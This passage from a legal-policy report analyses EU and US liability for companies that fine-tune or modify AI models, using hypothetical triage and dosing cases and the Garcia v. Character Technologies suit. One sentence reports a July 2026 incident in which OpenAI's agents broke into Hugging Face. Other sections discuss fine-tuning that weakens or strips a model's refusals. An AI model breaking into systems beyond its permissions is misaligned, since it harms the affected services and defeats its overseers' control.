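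This gives the first provider some say over who has duties later. If its assessment covers a wide range of planned changes, customers can make those changes without becoming providers. But the first provider has to assess all of them in advance, which costs more.

The test also applies to one system at a time, and Schnurr describes a hospital where this causes a problem. One system scores patients' risk before surgery, and two others use that score to advise on anaesthesia and to set ward alarms. The first vendor recalibrates its system within its approved plan, so it has made no substantial modification. The other two systems now receive scores unlike those their vendors tested them on, and they may perform worse although nobody has modified them. A chain of small model modifications creates a similar gap under the one-third rule.

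General-purpose systems usually have no conformity assessment to compare a change with. A company that uses a chat system to build a tool for filtering job applicants has clearly changed the system's purpose and becomes a provider. It is less clear whether a company becomes a provider if it gives all its staff a general assistant and HR employees use it to summarise and compare CVs. A low threshold for what counts as a change would turn many ordinary employers into providers.

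Schnurr wants the Commission to publish examples of changes that do and don't count as substantial modifications. The paper appeared in a series that CERRE's members, including Apple and Microsoft, supported or contributed to. Those members have an interest in narrow duties, but the ambiguities come from the Act itself.

### What the July 2026 amendment added

Article 25 already required the first provider to cooperate closely with the new one and to supply the information, technical access and other help it needed to comply. The amendment kept this general duty and spelled out what it includes. According to the Official Journal text, which Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, the first provider must do three things where relevant:

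- make available technical documentation "sufficient to assess compliance" with a provider's duties
- inform the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes"
- give it "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation"

The second item may help modifiers most, because a company that didn't build a system can easily miss its weaknesses. Article 25 still protects trade secrets, so the two providers may disagree about how much the original one must reveal.

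The amendment also made breaches of these duties punishable by fines under the Act. Mondaq gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies, and now also to the slightly larger "small mid-caps". None of the regulation's 47 recitals explains why the legislature changed Article 25.

A first provider can avoid the duty to cooperate if it has "clearly specified" that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. This exception makes sense only for the third route, since a system that is already high-risk can't be changed into one. Read literally, the exception makes the whole paragraph inapplicable, including the sentence that releases the first provider from its role, but this is presumably a drafting error.

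It is uncertain how clear the first provider has to be. The law firm Paul Weiss describes draft Commission guidelines on a related question, when a provider's own system counts as high-risk. Under the draft, a blanket ban on high-risk uses in the terms of service doesn't keep a system out of the high-risk class if its documentation or marketing makes such uses foreseeable. If regulators took the same view here, a developer that advertised its system to hospitals couldn't avoid cooperating by forbidding medical use in its terms.

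Article 25 applies from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products.

### What a model's developer must tell those who build on it

Under Article 53 of the Act, developers of general-purpose models already have a separate duty to inform companies that integrate the model into their own systems. Developers must provide at least the information listed in Annex XII, which covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats and licence, as well as the type and origin of its training data.

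Only the list for the authorities, in Annex XI, includes training compute and the number of data points used in training. A modifier is therefore entitled to only one of the two numbers in the usual compute formula, the parameter count, which isn't enough to calculate the one-third threshold.

The modifier could argue that it is entitled to more than the minimum in Annex XII, because Article 53 also requires the information to be good enough for companies building AI systems to meet their own obligations under the Act. Without the compute figure, a company close to the one-third threshold can't tell what its obligations are. The developer could reply that this duty is owed to companies that put the model into a product, not to those that retrain it, and that the figure is a trade secret.

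Modifiers of most open-weight models can't use this argument, because the open-source exemption covers both lists, as a table by the law firm Hogan Lovells shows.

They may have a better one if they are building a high-risk system. Another part of Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. This information could include the original model's training compute. The July amendment added AI models to the list of supplies that need such an agreement. Open-source tools and components are exempt, but the text expressly excludes general-purpose models from the exemption.

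So a developer that publishes a general-purpose model under an open licence seems to need a written agreement with every company that builds it into a high-risk system. Both sides risk a fine without one. Such agreements are hardly practical for a model that thousands of strangers download. CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), which summarises Schnurr's work, notes that the provider of a high-risk system may be unable to identify all of its suppliers. It recommends passing information through existing contracts, with some of it public, some confidential and the most sensitive part only for regulators.

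A developer could perhaps publish standard documentation with its licence and treat the two together as the agreement, though the Act doesn't say whether that is enough. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms. Until somebody settles the question, a cautious medical company has a reason to prefer a paid model whose developer will sign a contract.

### Software and components under the Product Liability Directive

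The AI Act lets authorities fine companies, but it doesn't give injured people a right to compensation. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) does. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*.

The new Product Liability Directive replaces one from 1985, under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. It explicitly covers software and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property or loss of data. They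 cannot claim for property used only for work or for data used even partly for work.

A component is any item, tangible or not, integrated into a product or connected to it, so a model inside an assistant is a component. The manufacturer of the finished product is liable for the defective components it integrates. The component's manufacturer is also liable if the component was defective and made the whole product defective, but it has a defence if the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from instructions the product's manufacturer gave it.

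Under the Product Liability Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, also counts as its manufacturer. Product-safety law, such as the AI Act's test for high-risk systems, determines which modifications are substantial. If no such test exists, a modification is substantial when it both changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk.

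A few hours of fine-tuning could meet both conditions. A modifier couldn't rely on having used far less than a third of the original compute, because that threshold comes from non-binding guidance on a different set of duties.

A modifier is not liable if the defect concerns a part of the product that the modification didn't affect. This exemption works well for a garage that changes a car's brakes and later faces a claim about the airbags. A modifier that has updated all of a model's weights would struggle to identify an unaffected part.

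### Open licences and free software

The words "outside the original manufacturer's control" cause a problem for open-weight models. Under the directive, a manufacturer controls a modification if it makes the change itself, or authorises or consents to somebody else's. An open licence authorises everyone to modify the model. On a literal reading, Company A would therefore control whatever Company B does to the weights, and could be liable even for defects that B introduced.

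Courts would probably resist this result. The directive's recitals explain that a manufacturer doesn't consent to the addition of a component merely by making it technically possible or by not forbidding it. A general permission to strangers is arguably closer to this than to approval of a particular change. But a licence does give written permission, so the argument isn't hopeless, and the Court of Justice would have to decide it. B gains little either way, because it is the manufacturer of any assistant it sells as its own product.

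The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exemption would normally cover a university that publishes a model's weights on a public website, but not a company that charges for them. It also would not cover a company that requires personal data in exchange for the weights, unless the company uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

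Many important open-weight developers fall between these cases. They give the weights away but sell access to the same model through a hosted service, or use the release to attract customers. Supplying something for free can still be part of a commercial activity, so a free release doesn't automatically qualify for the exclusion. If the exclusion does apply, a company that builds the free model into a commercial product is still liable for the model's defects.

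### A triage assistant and its duties under the AI Act

Suppose Company A, a commercial developer, publishes the weights of a general-purpose model under an open licence. Company B fine-tunes the model on 300,000 emergency-department records and sells hospitals an assistant that ranks arriving patients by urgency.

A woman comes in with nausea and back pain, which can be signs of a heart attack. A's model tends to associate these symptoms with minor illness. B fine-tuned it on records from hospitals where staff had often underestimated the urgency of these symptoms in women, which made the tendency worse. The assistant ranks her as non-urgent, the staff accept its ranking, and the delay leaves her with permanent heart damage.

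Emergency triage is on the Annex III list, so the assistant is a high-risk system. B is its provider because it developed the assistant and sells it under its own name. B's duties cover the whole assistant, including errors that come from A's model. B must also check the training data for bias, so it should have noticed the bias against women in the records. The hospital, as deployer, must follow B's instructions and assign competent staff to oversee the system. If the hospital retrained the assistant on its own records, it might become the provider itself.

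What A owes B depends on what A released. Weights alone are probably not an AI system, so the new list of things a first provider must hand over wouldn't apply, and A would owe B only what their written agreement, if any, specified. If A had released a complete chat assistant and B had repurposed it for triage, A would have to disclose the failure modes it knew about, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. B's right to learn about the model's weakness with women's symptoms could therefore depend on whether A had packaged the weights with a user interface.

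B's assistant is probably also a medical device that needs an outside check. If so, the amended AI Act requires B to follow the medical-device procedure and, as part of it, show that the assistant meets the Act's own requirements. It is unclear which of the Act's two starting dates applies to a system that belongs to both groups, so B would be wise to prepare for the earlier one, 2 December 2027.

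An assistant already on the market by the starting date falls under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If B launches in early 2027 and the injury happens that summer, B has not broken any of the AI Act's high-risk duties, because they don't apply yet. The patient would have to rely on medical-device law and the Product Liability Directive.

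### What the patient has to prove

The patient can sue B, A or both. Her claim against B is easier because B is liable for errors from either the original model or the fine-tuning, so she doesn't have to show which one the error came from. She must still show that the assistant was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that this caused her injury.

To succeed against A, she must show that the original model was defective and that it made the assistant defective. A would raise the component maker's defence, arguing that nobody can expect a general-purpose model to triage patients safely and that the fault lay in B's decision to use one without adequate testing. This defence would be weaker if A had promoted the model for health care, for instance by advertising its scores on a medical test.

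Several rules in the directive help the patient with evidence:

| What she shows | What the court does | In the triage case |
|---|---|---|
| Enough facts to make her claim plausible | Can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence | B hands over its logs, training records and test results for women |
| The defendant did not disclose that evidence | Presumes a defect | B says it kept no test results, or refuses to produce them |
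| The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm | Presumes a defect | B never carried out a check that medical-device law or the AI Act required |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use | Presumes a defect | Little help, since a wrong ranking can look reasonable |
| A defect, and harm of the kind it typically causes | Presumes that the defect caused the harm | A late diagnosis followed by heart damage |
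| Excessive difficulty of proof, and that a defect or causal link is likely | Presumes the defect, the link or both | She would have to explain how the model reached its ranking |

The last rule matters most for modified models. The directive's recitals give the inner workings of an AI system as an example of something a claimant may find too difficult to explain. But the rule applies only if disclosure has failed to settle the matter, and the claimant must still show that a defect or causal link is *likely*. Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions. B might prove, for example, that the claimant would have suffered the same heart damage with prompt treatment.

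Open weights give the patient an advantage against A. Her expert can download the original model, describe her symptoms to it in many ways, and compare its answers with those of B's version if the court makes B disclose it. Suppose the original model underestimates the urgency in 20% of these trials and B's version does so in 35%. That would be good evidence that both companies contributed, but it wouldn't show how to divide the blame, because nobody designed the original model to rank patients and its answers depend heavily on the expert's prompts.

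### Who pays in the end

If A and B are both liable, the patient can recover the full amount from either. Suppose the court awards her €400,000 and she collects it from B. B can then seek a contribution from A under national law. The directive has no formula for the split, but if the court attributes a quarter of the responsibility to A, B gets €100,000 back.

If A's release counts as non-commercial open-source software, A isn't liable under the directive and B has nobody to share the cost with. B could try a contract claim, but open licences usually disclaim all liability. B can also give up its right to a contribution by contract under the directive if A was a micro or small company when it released the software. These terms don't affect the patient, because companies can't limit their liability to her by contract.

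The hospital isn't a manufacturer as long as it only uses the assistant, and whether it owes the patient anything depends on national medical negligence law. Even if a nurse should have noticed the mistake, B owes the patient the full amount, though B may be able to recover part of it from the hospital.

### National laws and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Member states must turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* lists the deadline but does not include the number of states that have met it.

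Late implementation of the directive would hurt claimants. If her country hasn't implemented it, the patient can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. A court would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive, as far as the wording of that law allowed. She might be able to sue the state for the delay, but that would take a long time.

The 1985 rules continue to apply to products that were on the market before the deadline. If A published its weights in 2025 and B launched the assistant in 2027, the new rules would cover B's product. A could argue that its model is an older product still governed by the 1985 rules, under which software might not count as a product.

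National laws will also differ on whether a manufacturer is liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Normally it isn't, but member states can remove this defence under certain conditions, so A might escape liability in one country for a weakness that it would have to pay for in another.

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for cases that product liability doesn't cover. It dealt with claims based on fault, meaning that the defendant did something wrong. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's breach of duty had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

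Without that law, several claims in the triage case would depend on national fault rules. The patient would have to rely on those rules to sue the hospital, and to sue A if A's release was non-commercial. If the hospital lost money because the assistant failed, it would have to rely on the same rules or on its contract with B, because the Product Liability Directive protects only individuals.

The same is true of harm that involves no injury, damage to property or loss of data. Suppose a company fine-tunes A's model to select job applicants, and the modified model is biased against older people. EU equality law makes it easier for a rejected applicant to prove discrimination by the employer. But to get compensation from the companies behind the model, she would probably have to show whose training data caused the bias and which of them should have noticed it.

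## Garcia v. Character Technologies: suing the supplier behind a product

The patient in the triage example can rely on an EU directive that expressly makes component manufacturers liable. The United States has no comparable federal statute for AI, so an injured person there relies mainly on state law, much of which judges developed in cases about machines, cars and medicines. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida, raised the question of whether that law can hold a company liable if it didn't ship the product but allegedly supplied the technology inside it.

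In April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters. He became deeply attached to one of the characters, his mental health declined, and he died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google.

### What Garcia alleged about Google

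In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss. At this stage, before any trial, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks only whether they could plausibly make the defendant liable. The account that follows is therefore Garcia's, and no court has tested it.

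Shazeer and De Freitas worked at Google on LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into such a model's output. The two men left that November and launched Character.AI about a year later. In May 2023 Google began supplying the company with cloud computing and specialised chips. In August 2024 it agreed to a $2.7 billion deal for a non-exclusive licence to Character Technologies' model, and rehired the founders.

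Garcia alleged that the model behind the app "was invented and initially built at Google". If so, Google roughly corresponds to an original developer and Character Technologies to a modifier. The order doesn't establish whether Character Technologies started from Google's weights or trained a new model using similar methods. Google's spokesperson rejected the whole theory, telling Law360 that Google and Character.AI were entirely separate and that Google had made no component of the app (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

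### What the judge allowed her to argue

Garcia mainly argued that Google had supplied a component. In Florida, a component's manufacturer is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. The manufacturer is also liable if it substantially participated in building the component into the product, and this made the product defective and caused the harm.

Judge Conway held that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA's that Google had made public. She cited a case in which a brand-name drug company was not the supplier of a label that a generic drug maker had copied from it. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app couldn't have existed without Google's chips. The judge found these allegations sufficient.

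Open weights fall between published research and a custom-built part. Company B builds A's weights directly into its product, so a court could well call them a component. But if A has never dealt with B, it can hardly have participated in B's design, so the claimant would have to show that the weights were already defective when A released them.

The judge also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies, a claim that requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial assistance. Google's internal reports on LaMDA's dangers could support an inference that it knew the app was defective. On assistance, the judge distinguished *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court refused to hold platforms responsible for an ISIS attack merely because ISIS had used services open to everyone. Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies and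 offered them only to sophisticated customers. Publishing weights for anyone to download looks more like Twitter's services, while hosted fine-tuning with engineers assigned to one customer looks more like Google's.

All the defendants argued that the app was a service rather than a product, and that the First Amendment protected its output as speech. The judge was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned ideas or expressions in the conversations. This distinction could make a claim against A harder. A file of weights has no age check or user interface, so the claim would have to concern how the model responds, which is difficult to separate from what it expresses.

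The judge dismissed only one claim on its merits, the one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, told Law360 it was "historic" that Google could be liable as a component manufacturer, though the order only let Garcia try to prove that it was. Other courts may find the order persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

### How the case ended

Garcia agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its founders and Google before any jury heard the case, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026 reported in Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

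Parents in Colorado, New York and Texas brought similar suits against the two companies. Duffy reports that the defendants settled four cases besides Garcia's. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, describes the agreements as settlements "in principle". These cases are the clearest examples from 2025 and 2026 of suits against a supplier over another company's AI product, and none led to a ruling on whether Google was liable. No US court is publicly known to have decided such a claim against the developer of an open-weight model that someone else fine-tuned.

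Garcia's facts were also unusual. According to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, Character.AI began inside Google, left, and partly returned through the licence and the rehiring. Most original developers have no such history with the companies that modify their models.

### Obstacles to suing an open-weight developer

Suppose A publishes a model that declines to recommend doses of prescription drugs. B fine-tunes it on discharge letters, which are full of doses, and sells American clinics an assistant that answers patients' questions. The fine-tuning has weakened the refusals, but B hasn't noticed. The assistant tells a patient to double her dose of a blood thinner, and she suffers a serious bleed. She sues both companies.

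To sue A for negligence, the patient must show that A owed her a duty of care. In Florida, a duty arises when someone's conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others and that person is in a position to control the risk. Judge Conway found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged a duty because "Defendants" had released the app to the public. The judge didn't discuss Google separately, although only Character Technologies ran the app. A would argue that it lost all control once B downloaded the weights. The patient would answer that A controlled the risk when it chose what to publish and what to tell its users. If B had used A's hosted service, A's argument would be much weaker.

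The harm must also be foreseeable. The patient normally wouldn't have to show that A foresaw B's assistant or this particular mistake, only that harm of the same general kind was foreseeable. Since researchers had already documented this kind of accidental weakening, A would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the result.

A could still argue that B's conduct broke the chain of causation between A's release and the injury. Courts generally ask whether the later act was foreseeable, and another company's carelessness often is. A deliberate crime breaks the chain more readily, but not when the risk of that crime was the reason to take care. For example, a landlord who leaves a building's front door broken can be liable to a tenant attacked by an intruder.

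The component-parts rule gives A some further protection. A company that sells sound valves isn't normally liable when a customer puts one in a badly designed boiler, unless it helped design the boiler. A would compare its model to the valve. The patient could reply that a model whose safeguards weaken under ordinary fine-tuning isn't a sound component, especially if A advertised it as suitable for fine-tuning.

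If she claims strict liability, she doesn't have to prove carelessness, but changes made after the sale could defeat her claim. Under the traditional rule, which Florida has adopted, a seller is liable only if the product reaches the user without substantial change. Fine-tuning that updates every weight could well count as a substantial change. Many states make an exception for foreseeable modifications, but their rules differ.

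Two New York cases illustrate what that could mean for safeguards. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and the machine injured a worker's hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer wasn't liable for the altered design, even if the alteration was foreseeable. But in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a case about a meat grinder missing its safety guard, the same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn people about the danger of foreseeable modifications. By analogy, A might not be liable for building refusals that fine-tuning can weaken, but might be liable for failing to warn B of that risk. A could give this warning in a few sentences of documentation.

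### Accidental weakening and deliberate removal

Williams and colleagues point out that modifiers can increase risk by accident or on purpose. The law treats the two differently. Suppose that, unlike B, an anonymous modifier deliberately removes the refusals from A's model and posts the result online. A criminal uses it to write ransomware that shuts down a clinic, and a patient is injured.

| | B weakens refusals by accident | A modifier removes them on purpose |
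|---|---|---|
| Was the modification foreseeable? | Yes, from published research | Yes, for any open-weight model |
| Does it break the chain of causation? | Probably not | Often, and the criminal's act is a further break |
| Is it a substantial alteration? | Arguable, since B kept the model's safeguards as far as it knew | Probably |
| Best argument against A | A didn't warn B or make the refusals more robust | A released a dangerous model knowing that its safeguards would come off |
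| Who else can the patient sue? | B, which should have tested its product | People she may be unable to find |

A is therefore more exposed to claims over accidental weakening, although deliberate removal is the greater danger. But if a model is so capable that preventing deliberate misuse was A's main reason to take care, a court might treat the crime as part of the risk A created. SB 1047 would have imposed this kind of duty by statute for the largest models, while under ordinary negligence law the parties must argue it case by case.

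If A fine-tunes its own model to see how dangerous it can become, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, the results are good evidence that A took care. They are also evidence of what A knew, which is how Garcia used Google's research. Refusing to test wouldn't protect A from a negligence claim, because a court can ask what A should have known. But it could help A against a claim of aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge. That requirement gives lawyers a reason to discourage the research that safety depends on.

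### What licences and contracts can shift

The disclaimers in open licences work mainly against B. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, which Moonshot and OpenAI used, provide the material "as is" and exclude liability for damages. If B loses money because the model performed badly, these terms will often defeat B's claim against A.

A licence can also restrict what B does. If A forbids medical use and B ignores the ban, A may be able to sue B or end the licence, and can argue in court that B misused the model. But the ban suggests that A foresaw medical use.

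An indemnity is a promise by one company to cover another's losses. If B has promised to indemnify A and a court orders A to pay the patient $2 million, A can reclaim the money from B. But if B has only $300,000, A must cover the other $1.7 million itself. Large companies can make such promises credible by buying insurance, but an anonymous person who downloads the weights can't, and a standard open licence doesn't require an indemnity.

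These terms can divide the loss between the companies that sign them, but they can't take away the patient's right to sue, because she never agreed to them. Even an agreement with the user may fail. Character Technologies relied on the benefits it gave Setzer in return for his subscription and data, and Garcia responded by disaffirming any contract he had made as a minor.

### Two California laws on lawsuits

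California has passed two laws that affect such suits. AB 316, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system. According to DLA Piper (2025), they can't argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that others were at fault. In the blood-thinner case, A and B could each argue that the other was at fault, but neither could use the model's autonomy as a defense.

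SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, creates a voluntary audit system. A state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. The original bill, which the law firm Pillsbury called a "certification shield", would have protected developers from some lawsuits. Developers certified by an approved private body would have had an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even if the claimant proves her case.

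The final law has no such defence. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), when someone sues over the development, modification or use of AI, an audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Either side can therefore cite an audit that helps its case. The law creates no liability merely for failing to meet a standard.

The law will probably have little practical effect at first. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the agency has until 2028 to set its criteria. An audit of A's original model would also reveal little about B's version, because B's fine-tuning weakened the refusals. The law doesn't require either company to commission an audit.

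### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would create a federal right to sue over harmful AI. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and it is still in committee, according to PolicySoup's bill tracker, *AI LEAD Act*. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken express promises, and strictly liable for defective products that are unreasonably dangerous. The bill covers physical injury, financial and reputational harm, and some emotional distress.

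A deployer, meaning someone who uses or operates an AI system, would be liable as a developer if it made a "substantial modification". This is a deliberate change that alters the system's purpose, function, design or use and that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. A change that only reduces risk doesn't count. The original developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, but this exception doesn't cover claims that the developer was careless.

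Open licences cause the same problem here as under the EU directive. Because they permit every change in advance, B's fine-tuning might never count as a substantial modification, however much it changed the model. A would then lose the exception. If the licence banned removing refusals, doing so would be unauthorised, but A could still reasonably anticipate that people would ignore the ban. The more carefully A had studied hostile fine-tuning, the harder it would be for A to call the result unexpected.

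B might still be liable. The bill also defines a developer as anyone who "designs" or "produces" an AI system, and it counts fine-tuning as part of design, so a court could treat B as a developer in its own right. That seems the better reading, because otherwise a company could retrain a model, sell it under its own name and avoid a developer's liability simply because the licence was generous.

Under the bill, the deployer may also be liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, and can then seek reimbursement. An American company that ran an assistant on a Chinese open-weight model might have to pay for defects in the original model if the Chinese developer couldn't be brought to court. The bill would require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits, but someone who posts weights anonymously is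 unlikely to do so.

No matching rule makes the developer liable in place of an insolvent deployer. Suppose a court awards the patient $1 million and finds A 30% responsible and B 70%, but B is bankrupt. Under ordinary joint and several liability, she could collect the full amount from A. The bill makes defendants "jointly and severally liable", but only for the portion of harm each caused, so she might get only $300,000. The bill would also make contract terms between developers and deployers unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability, which might affect some indemnities.

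Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would also treat deployers who substantially modify a product as developers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a later Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. If that draft also displaced state negligence claims, suits like Garcia's would depend on how Congress worded the federal duty.

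Hawley has since argued for liability over the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. At a hearing on 30 September, he said that makers of faulty products "have to pay for it" (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). He and Senator Chris Murphy then introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

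### Liability before and after a catastrophe

Liability can cover dangers that no legislator thought of. Garcia didn't need a statute on how chatbots should treat lonely teenagers, because negligence law requires reasonable care whatever the danger. A law about catastrophes, such as SB 53, would not have covered the death of one person. A court also doesn't need a compute threshold to decide who counts as a modifier, because it can look at what each company did and knew.

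The prospect of being sued may also make companies more careful. JURIST reports that after the lawsuits, Character.AI added parental controls and later barred under-18s from open-ended chat. The suits probably contributed to these changes, though bad publicity may have too.

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University quoted by JURIST, argues that strict liability could discourage AI systems that do more good than harm, because courts see the harm but can't weigh all the less visible benefits. His argument applies with some force to open weights, because A earns nothing from most of the products that use its free model but could face claims over any of them. It applies less to negligence, where the patient has to show that A acted unreasonably.

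Lawsuits are also slow, and they usually begin after someone has been hurt. Garcia settled almost two years after her son's death. She had records of his conversations that identified the product he had used. After an attack with a privately modified model, investigators might find no records, and the victims might never learn whose model the attacker had used.

Even with perfect proof, a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a modifier with $20 million in assets makes a change that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is $10 million:

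0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million

But the modifier can lose only its $20 million, so its expected loss is $20,000, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. If A is also liable and has $5 billion in assets, A's expected loss is about $5 million, which gives it a much better reason to take precautions. This supports allowing claims against the supplier, though half of the expected damage would still be uncovered. Williams and colleagues consider clarifying how tort law applies to modifiers as an alternative to new regulation. They note that this would keep regulation narrow but may not be enough to deal with the risks.

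## Proposals for other tests of when a modifier should take over duties

Training compute is easy to count, but it is a poor measure of how a modification changed a model. Researchers have proposed tests based instead on safeguards, behaviour or likely harm. This section compares those tests using three hypothetical modifications of the same model. Company A trained the model, which has 200 billion parameters, on 17 trillion tokens. That took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model is in the EU's systemic-risk class.

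- A biology start-up trains it on 80 million tokens of laboratory notes about pathogens, and it becomes much better at explaining why an experiment with a dangerous virus failed.
- A publisher trains it on 6.8 trillion tokens of Japanese text, and it learns Japanese but gains no other ability.
- Company B fine-tunes it on 5 million tokens of discharge letters and doesn't notice that it now refuses fewer dangerous requests.

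Under the EU's one-third rule, only the publisher becomes a provider, because it used 40% as much compute as A. The start-up used about 0.0005% and B about 0.00003%. The rule therefore covers the harmless modification but not the two dangerous ones. A fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, as in SB 1047, would cover none of the three.

Compute may work better as a test for export control than for safety. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a US rule that has since been rescinded, required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule applied from 10^26 operations, and Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* explains that later fine-tuning counted towards the total. Published weights and models derived from them were exempt, though National Law Review reports an exception that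 depended on additional training operations. This approach makes sense if the aim is to keep advanced abilities away from hostile governments, because a company that has added little to a public model has little to protect, but in safety law a small addition can matter a great deal.

### Binding modifiers as a last step

Williams and colleagues set out three options for lawmakers, who could also combine them:

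| Option | Examples of measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate modifiers | Register, update the original documentation, test the modified model, repair safeguards, report incidents | Burdens many small firms, some of which can't see enough of the original model to test it properly |
| Regulate original developers | Test for harmful modifications, vet customers, monitor or limit fine-tuning, leave a safety margin | Gives regulators no direct power over a dangerous modifier, and many measures don't work for open weights |
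| Add no new regulation | Clarify tort law, publish voluntary guidance | May give companies too little reason to reduce risks |

Regulating only original developers would create a loophole. If the law stopped a developer from training on certain data, it could set up a subsidiary to fine-tune the model on that data. Developers might also respond to such rules by banning useful modifications or storing their customers' conversations for long periods to prove that they were monitoring them.

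Williams and colleagues think that, ideally, the law should bind a modifier only if two conditions hold. First, the modifier has raised a risk to an unacceptable level, or is likely to. Second, binding the modifier as well as the original developer would meaningfully reduce that risk. A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service might meet the first condition but not the second, since the company holding the weights may be better able to fix the problem.

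One proposal is for governments to start with voluntary guidance. Modifiers would choose models that come with proper documentation, update that documentation, and report incidents. Original developers would warn modifiers about risky changes and recommend tests for the modified model. Once lawmakers regulate original developers, those developers would have to identify modifications that could make the risk unacceptable and add safeguards where feasible. Modifiers would get duties of their own only if modified models still caused enough harm.

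Waiting for evidence of harm keeps the rules narrow, but injuries are so hard to trace to a modification that the evidence may never appear. Waiting is also unwise when a weapon could kill thousands the first time someone uses it. Better records would make injuries easier to trace. EU food businesses must be able to identify who supplied each product and whom they supplied, and Williams and colleagues suggest that modifiers could keep similar records of the original model and their changes.

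For the last step, Williams and colleagues sketch a test made up of three questions:

- Do the rules for original developers already cover the original model?
- Did the modifier significantly alter its safeguards, either intentionally or knowingly?
- If not, does the modifier have other reasons to believe that the change could have created an unacceptable risk?

A modifier is bound if the answer is yes to the first question and to either of the others. It must then register and describe its changes, and show either that the risk is still acceptable or that it has dealt with the risk, for example by limiting who can use the model. Often it could do this by showing that A's "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough, still holds.

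Regulators could specify what counts as a reason for concern. The paper's examples are a warning from the original developer, a large gain on tasks used in high-risk fields, and heavy use of compute. For compute, it gives an illustrative figure of 10% of the threshold at which the original developer's duties begin. If that threshold were 10^25 FLOP, the figure would be 10^24 FLOP, about a seventh of what the one-third rule allows for A's model.

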